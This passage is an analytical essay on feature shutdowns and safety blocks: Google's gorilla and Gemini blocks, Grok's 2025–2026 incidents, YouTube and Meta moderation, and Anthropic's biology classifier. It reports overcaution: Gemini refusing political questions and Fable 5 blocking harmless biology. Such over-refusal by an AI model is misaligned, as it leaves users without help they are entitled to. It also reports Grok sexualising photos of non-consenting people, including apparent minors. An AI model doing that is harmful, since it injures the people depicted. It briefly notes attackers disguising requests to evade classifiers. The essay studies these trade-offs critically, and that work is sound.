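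A narrower rule might have helped, such as applying the gorilla label only when a separate check found no person in the photo. But software that mislabels a person as a gorilla may well fail to detect the person in that check too.

A company can easily underestimate the value of a function it has disabled. A repeat of the 2015 error would be widely reported, but someone who searches for a gorilla and finds nothing will probably blame the app and scroll through the photos instead. Photos often hides pictures that its software is unsure about, so users can't easily tell a deliberate block from an ordinary miss. Customers also had little reason to switch, because Apple's app had the same gap. Google employees would presumably be blamed if they restored the label and it went wrong, but not for leaving it off.

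The evidence that users stayed quiet is weak, because most complaints to a company never become public. The New York Times mentions one public complaint, from an iPhone user who wrote on Apple's forum in 2019 that the software could not find monkeys.

The election block was much easier to notice, because Gemini told users that it was refusing and they could put the same question to ChatGPT. A reviewer for Android Authority called Gemini the most censored chatbot he had tested and found its political blocks excessive. Conservative media treated the refusals as bias, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were counting refusals to discuss certain political topics against their own models when they measured bias. Keeping the block had also begun to hurt Google's reputation. This may have hastened its end, though the better election data would also explain the change.

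Google also accepted more risk with Gemini than with the gorilla label. Raghavan wrote that he could not promise Gemini would never produce another embarrassing or offensive result, only that Google would act when it found a problem. That standard allows a feature to return once it is much better. With the gorilla label, Google seems to have been waiting until it was nearly certain the mistake would not recur. Mitchell had supported removing the label "at least for a while", but Google never said publicly how long the removal would last.

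## Grok in 2025 and 2026: restrictions that came late or covered too little

Google's blocks mostly stopped too much for too long. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the opposite mistake in January 2026. For days it let people use its chatbot Grok to undress others in photos, and then it blocked only some of the ways to do it. Six months earlier, it had dealt with a different fault in Grok within a day.

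Grok has a public account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone can mention the account in a post to ask a question or have a picture altered, and the reply is public. People can also use Grok privately, in its own app or on its website. xAI can therefore stop Grok's public replies without cutting off private users, as it did in July 2025.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's X account. The change accidentally revived old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI noticed bad answers the next morning and disabled the account at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the faulty code went live. These details come from xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

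By then Grok had posted several antisemitic comments, some praising Adolf Hitler, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025). xAI began deleting them and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that evening. xAI later removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published Grok's new system prompt.

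The freeze stopped harmless public replies along with the harmful ones. But the disruption was limited because people could still chat with Grok privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes. The freeze also stopped the public posts before xAI had published any explanation of the fault.

That explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, notes that xAI had instructed Grok over the preceding holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers all probably contributed.

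Grok had failed in a similar way before, engaging in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. In July a congressional task force asked what had happened to those checks (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI's remedy in May seems to have been too narrow to prevent the same kind of fault from recurring, because a review of prompt changes could easily miss a change to other code that revives an old prompt.

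### The image editor and its three restrictions

In August 2025, fifteen groups asked the authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and video. The tool was then part of a separate app with some barriers to using photos of real people, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). In December, xAI offered image generation and editing to all Grok users. It also built the editor into X, so a stranger could take a photo from someone's post, sexualise it and share the result on the same network (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

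Demand for Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that users flocked to X and in many cases asked Grok to remove the clothes from pictures of women and children. Grok posted the results publicly.

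On 2 January the French government accused Grok of producing "clearly illegal" sexual content, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The editor stayed on at that point, and the restrictions came later.

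| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users may create images with Grok on X | Paying users can still sexualise photos |
| 14 January | Grok's X account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January | X blocks pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and the like in countries where they are illegal | Other countries, and Grok's own app and website |

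The paywall restricted who could use the editor, but the problem was what the editor would do. Free users lost harmless edits, such as brightening a holiday photo, while subscribers could still make images of colleagues undressed. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that xAI introduced the paywall to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. It also cut the number of images significantly. But Virginia's attorney general later argued in court that for those who paid, "it simply made that generation profitable" (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026).

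The restrictions of 14 January were closer to a targeted fix, and they largely worked in public. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made some milder changes to their clothing. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes tests in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts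 (67%). A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. AI companies were therefore able to build a targeted safeguard by January 2026, even if xAI had not.

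In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tried the tool in the autumn, shortly before the state sued.

### How many images Grok made

Researchers made three estimates of how many sexualised images Grok's X account posted in those weeks.

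| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Sexualised images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | 1.8 million, women only | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Random sample of 20,000 | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day of posts | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

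Conger and colleagues got their total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to judge whether those were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. They call their 41% estimate conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and counted 12,995 as sexualised. Applying that share to a total of 4.6 million images gives the 3.0 million in the table, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Its definition also covers anyone in underwear or swimwear.

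The researcher Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of people), counted sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). A fourth study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), looked mainly at the days before the surge. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for this AI Forensics report and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

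With 20,000 images, the sampling error on the 65% share is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000, but a count of 101 is consistent with a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds an error that nobody has measured.

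The largest uncertainty is whether people had agreed to the edits, which the group did not assess, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and some of the people shown may not exist. The totals are therefore upper limits on the number of abusive images.

### What each day of delay allowed

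xAI could hardly have known on 31 December what Musk's post would set off. By 2 January, when a government had publicly called the images illegal, it had no such excuse. The paywall came six days later. Oh's count gives a low estimate of what Grok's account posted in that time, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's gives a high one.

Low estimate: 6,700 × 24 hours × 6 days ≈ 965,000 sexualised images

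High estimate: 3,002,712 ÷ 11 days × 6 days ≈ 1,640,000 sexualised images

Appearing to show children: 23,338 ÷ 11 days × 6 days ≈ 12,700

Each day of delay therefore allowed between 160,000 and 270,000 sexualised images, about 2,100 of which appeared to show children. The high estimate may be too low for early January, because its average includes two quieter days before the surge. These figures exclude anything people made privately in the app. They also exclude the six days between the paywall and the ban on edits, when Grok made fewer images but paying users could still sexualise photos.

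Deleting images later did not undo the harm. Of the images of children in the group's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. People could also have copied any of the images while they were up.

### The national blocks

Indonesia announced on 10 January that it would temporarily restrict access to Grok (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and Malaysia followed the next day. Both countries blocked the whole chatbot, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines also imposed a block.

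Malaysia lifted its restriction after just under two weeks, once it had confirmation that X had added safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that the Philippines had restored access by about 25 January. Indonesia waited until 1 February, 22 days after its announcement. It restored access because X had committed in writing to take "concrete steps", and an official said the ministry would keep checking Grok and could suspend it again, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

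These blocks were much broader than any restriction xAI imposed. People in the affected countries lost access to Grok's question answering, summarising, coding and internet search because of its image editor. It is unclear how many of them depended on these functions, and most could presumably have used another chatbot. The governments had few narrower options, since only xAI could remove the image editor alone.

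X had stopped its public account from making the worst edits by 14 January, so for the last 18 days of Indonesia's block, people went without the text functions because of a problem that had already shrunk. Still, Indonesia had reason to be cautious about taking a company's word. Grok complied with two-thirds of the prompts in the second Reuters test, in late January, after Malaysia had restored access. The reporters were in Britain and the United States, so their results do not show what users in Malaysia could do.

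### xAI's defence and the regulators' cases

xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, maintains that it acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It takes action against their accounts, notifies the police and wants them prosecuted, according to its statement in Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, "Literally zero", as Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes* reports. That can be true alongside the estimate of 23,000, because the campaign group also counted children in underwear or swimwear.

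Musk also said that with adult content enabled, Grok was meant to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real people. A ban on all sexual images would therefore have removed material that xAI offered on purpose and that may be lawful.

Critics reply that the misuse followed from xAI's own choices. Virginia's attorney general cites a published system prompt that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler, 2026), filed in June, alleges that the plaintiff, Mr Kim, had repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety virtually guaranteed unlawful acts. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and that X's three annual risk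 reports never mentioned Grok.

The critics have the stronger argument. The users who made the images bear responsibility, but xAI waited six days after France's complaint to restrict the editor and twelve to block the edits themselves, while rival chatbots refused such requests.

Regulators have moved even more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because British law does not cover that kind of generation. That service was also the part of Grok that xAI restricted least. In its October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had not yet made any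 findings on X's compliance.

The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January and was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In the United States, California ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing such images. Baltimore sued in March (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection law on 23 November, and both cases remain unresolved. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend on what the courts count as one violation.

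### Switching off the editor on the first day

If xAI had disabled all of Grok's image generation on X on 2 January, it would have stopped about 273,000 sexualised images and 147,000 other images a day, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures.

Precision = 273,000 ÷ (273,000 + 147,000) = 65%

That is far higher than a shutdown usually achieves, because most of what the feature produced was the very thing people were complaining about.

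The figure is lower if many of the sexualised images were consensual or showed imaginary people. If only one in ten of those images was abusive, a shutdown would have stopped 27,300 abusive images a day and about 393,000 harmless ones, or roughly 14 harmless images for each abusive one. Even then, a shutdown seems justified, because a user who can't alter a picture with Grok loses a little fun or convenience and can use another program, while a woman whose undressed likeness appears under her own post may suffer for a long time.

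The loss of harmless use would also have shrunk quickly. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post, about 35,000 a day, so most of the later demand came from the craze. xAI had opened the editor to everyone only that month, so few people had probably come to rely on it, just as few relied on Gemini's pictures of people when Google paused them.

Disabling only the editor, and leaving Grok able to make pictures from text, would have preserved more legitimate use than disabling both, but it would also have stopped less abuse. The published counts do not separate edited photos from pictures made from text, so the difference is unknown, but the complaints were overwhelmingly about altered photos. Neither measure would have ended the abuse. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of nonconsensual AI images on X goes much further than Grok, and some users would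 have moved to other tools. But those tools had never been as easy to use as Grok or reached as many people, so many users would probably not have bothered.

xAI would have paid a commercial price. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement over the previous four days, though he did not mention the images. Against that, an early shutdown might well have averted the national blocks, which took the whole chatbot away from users in at least three countries, and it would have weakened the lawsuits.

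On balance, disabling the editor on 2 January would have done much less harm than xAI's actual response. xAI also had very few safety staff, and they could have switched off a function far more quickly than they could build a reliable filter. They could then have worked on narrower rules, such as letting people decide whether Grok may edit what they post, which 35 attorneys general requested, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. But the shutdown would have had to cover Grok's app and website as well as X, or users could have kept making the same images in private.

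## Emergency automated moderation at YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2023

Video and social media platforms can count some of their mistakes. If YouTube removes a video, the person who posted it can appeal, and a successful appeal is a false positive that the company has confirmed. Google's block on searches for gorillas left no similar record, so nobody could count the people who searched for one and gave up. YouTube set its moderation software to remove more than usual in 2020, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did the same in 2023. A pandemic in the first case and a war in the second had left the companies with more suspicious posts than their staff could check, so they let the software decide more often, although it had not developed a fault.

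### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally sends suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When Covid-19 emptied the review offices in March 2020, YouTube let the software remove many videos that no person had seen, knowing that some of them broke no rules. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

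The company was strictest about violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted lower accuracy and removals more than tripled. The removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, child safety accounted for 33.5% of all removals that quarter and spam, previously the most common reason, for 28.3%.

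YouTube tried to limit the damage to creators. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a whole channel, so YouTube did not issue them for videos that no person had reviewed unless it was very confident that the video broke a rule. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

The table takes removal figures from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* and Social Media Today, appeal figures from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020), and rounded figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The percentages are calculated from these figures.

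| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5,887,021 | 6.1 million | 11,401,696 |
| Appeals | 108,779 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,471 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube removed 87% more videos in the second quarter of 2020 than in the first, and it reinstated almost four times as many. If its moderation software had stayed as accurate as before, YouTube would have reinstated about 77,000 videos instead of 161,000.

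The columns do not match up perfectly because creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals concern videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains. The first quarter of 2020 also includes the start of the lockdown. Google later corrected the 2019 data, which had included some appeals against other penalties and some reinstatements that never happened, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. None of this is likely to explain a doubling in the success rate.

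Three-quarters of the videos YouTube removed had ten views or fewer. Most owners of wrongly removed videos therefore probably had only a small audience to lose at that point, but most of the rightly removed videos had not yet harmed many people either.

YouTube began bringing more reviewers back in September 2020, about six months after sending them home, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). The Financial Times, quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), called the software "overzealous censors" and reported that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules.

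### Why appeals undercount mistakes

YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second quarter. Its error rate was higher than that if some creators with a good case didn't appeal, or appealed and lost.

Wrongful removals = videos reinstated ÷ share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appeal and win

| Share who appeal and win | Wrongful removals | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
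| 100% | 161,000 | 1.4% |
| 25% | 644,000 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 1,610,000 | 14% |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Spammers and others who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal, so it would also be wrong to assume that half of all removals, or 5.7 million, were mistakes because half of the appeals succeeded. The appeals data therefore leave a range from 161,000 to several million mistakes.

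The number of appeals also depends on people's willingness to complain. In a later quarter, Google counted 482,453 appeals against 9,456,987 removals, or 5.1%. More people appealed than in 2020, but only 15% of the appeals succeeded, far fewer than before.

Facebook, which owned Instagram, also sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and could not always offer appeals in the months that followed, as its vice-president Rosen (2020) acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. People could still register disagreement, and the company reviewed many of these cases. EFF, an American digital rights group, compared figures from before and after the change. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content and restored 690 of them, including 500 after an appeal. In the second quarter, it recorded no appeals, removed more than 380,000 such posts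 and restored only 70.

The change was even larger for images that Instagram had removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. Instagram restored 16,200 images after users appealed in the first quarter, but only ten in the second. Removals fell by about half, which is too little to explain the drop, and the software almost certainly did not become nearly perfect in three months.

Companies can also find mistakes without relying on appeals. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had wrongly removed as terrorist content, about 6% of such removals, without any appeal from users. A company can also estimate its precision (the share of removals that were correct) by having people recheck a random sample. By rechecking 1,000 removed videos, YouTube could have estimated its precision to within about three percentage points.

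### What Meta changed in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and hateful posts surged on Meta's platforms. Meta's classifiers score how likely a post or comment is to break a rule, and Meta acts on anything that scores above a threshold. Meta normally hides a comment when the software is 80% certain that the comment is hostile speech, according to The Markup (2024).

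The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reports that managers made the filters stricter after the attack and then, when hateful comments kept appearing, made them stricter again for the Palestinian territories alone. The threshold for hiding comments fell to 40% in the Middle East and 25% in the Palestinian territories, according to the newspaper's figures in 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta’s Letter* (2024). (7amleh is a Palestinian digital rights group.)

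A made-up example shows what such a change does. Suppose 6,000 comments score 25% or more, and the scores are accurate on average.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 40% | 2,100 | 900 | 70% |
| 25% | 3,060 | 2,940 | 51% |

Each reduction in the threshold catches more abuse but hides more harmless comments for each abusive one. Going from 40% to 25% hides another 960 rule-breaking comments and 2,040 harmless ones. Three out of four comments that score exactly 25% are harmless.

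A surge in abuse is a reason to lower the threshold somewhat. If rare hostile comments become three times as common and nothing else changes, a comment that once had a 25% chance of breaking the rules now has about a 50% chance. But war also brings news footage and angry but permissible comments that software can mistake for violations, which lowers that chance. The scores were probably least reliable where Meta depended on them most, because its tools performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and sometimes had too little Hebrew data.

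Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing whole posts, including the thresholds for graphic violence, hate speech and incitement. It said these changes covered content from both Israel and Gaza, in every language. The stricter setting for Palestinian comments is harder to reconcile with Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes internal messages in which an engineer warned at the time that the setting could introduce "a new bias" against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the measure and said a spike in hateful content from the Palestinian territories had made it necessary.

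### The hospital and hostage videos

Two users whose posts Meta had removed appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation and whose rulings bind the company. The Board ruled on both cases in December 2023, in its first expedited decisions.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November. It showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against visible internal organs, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence score was high. Meta concluded that it could not tell whether any organs were visible only after the Board chose the case. It then restored the video behind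 a warning screen. Its policy should have allowed this from the start because the user was raising awareness of the violence.

The Board considered such footage particularly valuable because few journalists could enter Gaza, internet access was unreliable, and the video might help to establish whether someone had broken the laws of war. Removing it could also deprive people nearby of information they needed for their safety. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But given the classifier's high confidence when it rejected the appeal, Meta might well have also removed the video under the old threshold.

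The automatic rejection also shows another weakness in appeals data. If the same software reviews both the post and the appeal, its mistakes can be counted as correct removals.

Meta removed the hostage video by a different method. It had put the footage in a bank of known videos and was automatically deleting copies, according to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023). The technology matched copies precisely, but it enforced a broad rule that banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even when someone posted it to condemn the attack.

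About a week after the attack, a user posted a video on Facebook of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away. The caption urged people to understand what had happened. The woman's family was using the footage in a campaign for her release. Israeli officials and news organisations were also sharing footage of the attacks, partly to answer people who denied they had happened.

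The Board accepted the ban for the first days, when Hamas was broadcasting videos of hostages and might have gone on to show executions, but thought Meta took too long to adapt afterwards. Around 20 October, the company began allowing such videos with a warning, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, for new posts only, and did not announce it until 5 December. Meta held back partly because it was unsure that it had enough staff to check these posts, but families campaigning for a hostage's release lost weeks to the delay.

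Meta restored both posts but kept them out of Instagram's and Facebook's recommendations, which limited their audience. The Board called this disproportionate. Like YouTube, Meta had withheld strikes for some automatic removals, which protected people's accounts but not their posts.

### How many posts Meta lost, and for how long

In the nine days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic. When US senators asked, Meta would not give separate figures for each language and did not say how often it reinstated posts, according to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024). The total therefore does not show how many removals were mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of suppressed content from more than 60 countries, but the cases were not a representative sample.

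Reducing a post's reach may leave even less of a record than removing it. The BBC found that engagement with 20 Palestinian news organisations on Facebook fell by 77% in the year after the attack. Engagement rose by 37% for 20 Israeli organisations and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. Meta denied deliberately suppressing anyone and said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. The comparison does not establish how much of the fall the lower thresholds caused. If Meta did reduce the reach of posts without removing them, the people who posted them may never have known there was anything to appeal.

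Meta had not restored its old removal thresholds by 11 December 2023, 65 days after the attack. By April 2024 it was telling campaigners that it had lifted "most" of its temporary measures. In December 2024 it told the BBC that it had reversed its wartime policy changes, but did not say when. The lower thresholds therefore lasted at least about two months, and perhaps more than a year.

### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement

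In January 2025 Meta roughly reversed what it had done in October 2023. It announced that its software would concentrate on serious violations, act on most lesser ones only after a user reported them, and require greater confidence before removing a post.

Meta soon reported fewer mistakes. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at half, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is sound, because a company that halves its removals also halves its mistakes if its software stays equally accurate. Precision would show whether the remaining decisions had also improved, but Meta began publishing it only in late 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

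Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. That meant at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, or more than half a million a day. Meta instead emphasized that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people published. That figure is close to its false positive rate, and it is much lower than the share of removals that were wrong because nearly all posts are harmless. In the following quarter Meta described the mistake rate as steady, though its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also records that false positives more than doubled.

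Harmful content has increased in at least one category. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people posting such content and partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had reached 0.20–0.21%, or about one view in 500, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Instagram's share rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% in the first half of 2026.

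The retreat probably caused some of the early increase, since Meta named it as a cause. It is much less clear how much the retreat contributed to the later increase, which Meta attributes to world events. Meta has also begun using AI to measure how common harmful content is, so the newest figures may not be fully comparable with older ones.

Over the same half-year, adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, which it had begun using to find violations its older systems missed. A better classifier can catch more harmful posts without removing more harmless ones, whereas in 2023 Meta could only lower the threshold on its existing classifiers.

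## Claude Fable 5's block on almost all biology questions, June to August 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology. Fable 5 had not caused an incident, but Anthropic thought it could help someone build a biological weapon and did not yet have a classifier that could reliably tell dangerous biology from the rest. Anthropic therefore used a crude classifier at launch and replaced it with a more precise one about two months later. Outside groups tested the model soon after its release, which makes this the best measured case of an operator blocking a whole topic.

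People who asked a blocked question in Anthropic's apps still got an answer, but from a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirected such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to carry out the dangerous ones. The same arrangement covered chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

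### How the block worked

The biology classifier checks both what users ask and what Fable 5 writes. To build it, Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, describing what to block and what to allow. It then prepares examples that follow these rules and trains the classifier on them.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) arranges biology requests along a line, with clearly harmless ones at one end, clearly harmful ones at the other and dual-use research in between. The classifier blocks everything past a boundary that Anthropic deliberately sets on the harmless side of dual-use research. It therefore also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless.

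Blocking a margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones helps because classifiers make mistakes and people disguise what they want. Suppose someone who wants to make a toxin more potent rewrites the request as a homework question. If the classifier blocks only obviously dangerous requests, the new wording may get through. If it also blocks homework about toxins, it stops the disguised request but blocks real students' questions too. When Fable 5 launched, the margin seems to have included most of a school biology course.

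The fallback reduced the harm done by such a broad block. When a harmless question was blocked, the user still got another model's answer instead of a refusal, and lost only the difference between that answer and Fable 5's. A student who asks what mitochondria do would hardly notice, while a scientist designing a protein could lose most of what made Fable 5 worth using. By August, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and made it the fallback for biology, which presumably reduced the loss further. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

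Anthropic (2026) states that its web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switched blocked requests to a fallback model and told the user which model had answered. Through the API, a blocked request failed and returned a reason. Developers who wanted a fallback had to turn it on or write their own.

### Why Anthropic treated biology as a special danger

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it went much further with Fable 5 because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Such attackers can ask for help with one research step at a time without asking how to make a weapon, and each step may look like ordinary biology.

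Legitimate research often involves the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that receives only one request from such a project may be unable to identify the project's purpose.

Anthropic's tests gave it some reason for concern. In one, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The experimental results were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them. Models of Fable 5's class did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

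Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that reports its safety tests, compares the model with two thresholds:

- **CB-1:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

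Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. The broad biology classifier was mainly a response to that danger, since older, narrower classifiers already dealt with the CB-1 danger.

Outsiders have had little chance to check these judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which concerns the later model Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic's assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and that the company has disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. These are good reasons to want outside review, but they don't show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

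### How much harmless use the block stopped

The most detailed evidence is an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
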